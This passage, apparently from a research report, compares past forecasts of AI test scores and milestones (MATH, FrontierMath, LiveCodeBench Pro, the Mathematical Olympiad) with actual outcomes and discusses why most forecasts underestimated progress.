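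Details of the experiment also changed the results. Scores on a test of common-sense questions went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Measuring *x* on computer code instead of web text could reverse which of two training collections looked better. Some failures to find a trend had more to do with the experiments than with the abilities being tested. One test showed no trend in a study whose models were too similar in pretraining error, but did show one in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues note that better methods may make predictions more reliable.

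Their results are compatible with those of Ruan and colleagues, who studied many more families of models and predicted test scores mainly from other test scores. A model's scores on established tests seem to predict its score on a new test better than its pretraining error does.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same pretraining error have matching abilities if their pretraining data are also the same, even when their sizes and designs differ. It adds that a careful choice of metrics removes some irregularities but not all. The need for matching data is a serious restriction, since developers regularly change their training text and Patel and Han attribute most of the recent progress in pretraining to better data. Pretraining error is therefore least reliable as a guide to abilities when developers improve their data.

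### Forecasters' records

Past forecasts show how well people anticipated AI progress. Most of them predicted scores on existing tests, so they are better evidence about forecast errors than about how much warning people get before a new application appears.

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. The best model then solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, 21% by 2023 and 52% by 2025. In June 2022 Google's Minerva solved 50.3%, close to the level forecast for 2025. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes this progress as much faster than predicted. *AI forecasting two years in* places the result in the far tail of the forecasters' predictions, so the error was larger than their stated uncertainty allowed for.

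Reuse contributed directly to this error. Minerva's developers started from PaLM, an already trained language model that solved 8.8% of the problems. With PaLM alone, the forecast of 13% would have been slightly too high. Fine-tuning on scientific and mathematical text raised the score to 33.6%, and submitting the most common of many answers raised it to 50.3%. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 2,000 for this combination.

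The test's format may also have contributed, because a MATH problem takes several steps and only the final answer counts. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* suggested that mathematics scores might rise in jumps, since a model that becomes reliable at basic arithmetic or algebra can suddenly solve many more problems.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that later occurred.

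| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models improve performance on all four tests, so these mistakes are closer to one mistake about the general pace of progress, repeated four times, than to four independent ones. A shared base would produce this pattern.

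The Olympiad result is less surprising than the probabilities suggest. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved that year happened to be no harder than ones it could already solve. If the problems had been harder, equally capable AI might have won gold later.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology does not explain the errors. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a program that extended the current trend. But many of those questions were about slow changes or unlikely events, so this result does not show that extending trends works equally well for AI.

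The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly asked experts for forecasts about AI since 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The table compares three of the panel's median forecasts with later events, using LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

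| Question | When the panel answered | Median expert | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Best score in 2026 on the hard problems of a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro | November–December 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
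| Longest task, in human time, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

All three outcomes came sooner than the median expert thought likely, or nearly did, but each needs some qualification. The programming test had only 15 hard problems at that point, so 33% means five of them. One reader of the institute's report pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them. On the mathematics question, some panellists gave low probabilities because the prize cannot be awarded until at least two years after a solution is published. Others thought such problems needed new concepts that current AI could not develop, but the solution OpenAI published a year later counts against that view.

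Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many other forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. The leaders of AI companies were the main exception and tended to expect progress slightly too soon.

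Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had set many of his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, but on a curve like the one Ruan and colleagues fitted, it is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

Other forecasters came much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research. Their forecast of 88% on a test of fixing software faults was about 7 points too high, while their forecasts were about 13 points too low for computer use and 20 points too low for cybersecurity.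 They did worse on revenue, expecting three AI companies to reach a combined annualised total of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Most of these people came through an AI newsletter and social media, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected that milestone to come later forecast the test scores about equally well, so expecting fast progress may not explain the group's success. One-year forecasts are also easier than the three-year forecasts in the 2022 tournament, but even a year can be too long to forecast accurately. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a forecast of METR's time horizon, made in January 2026 for the whole year, that already looked too low by early March.

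Most of the forecasts that were far off about AI's abilities underestimated how fast they would improve. Forecasters can correct for a consistent bias, as Todd did, so these errors are weak evidence that progress is inherently unpredictable. Only the error in the 2021 MATH forecast is clearly linked to reuse, because PaLM alone scored below the forecast and additions to it raised the score far above. The later errors coincided with larger training runs, new training methods and more use of AI in research, and the forecasters' records do not separate the effects of these changes from those of building on earlier models.
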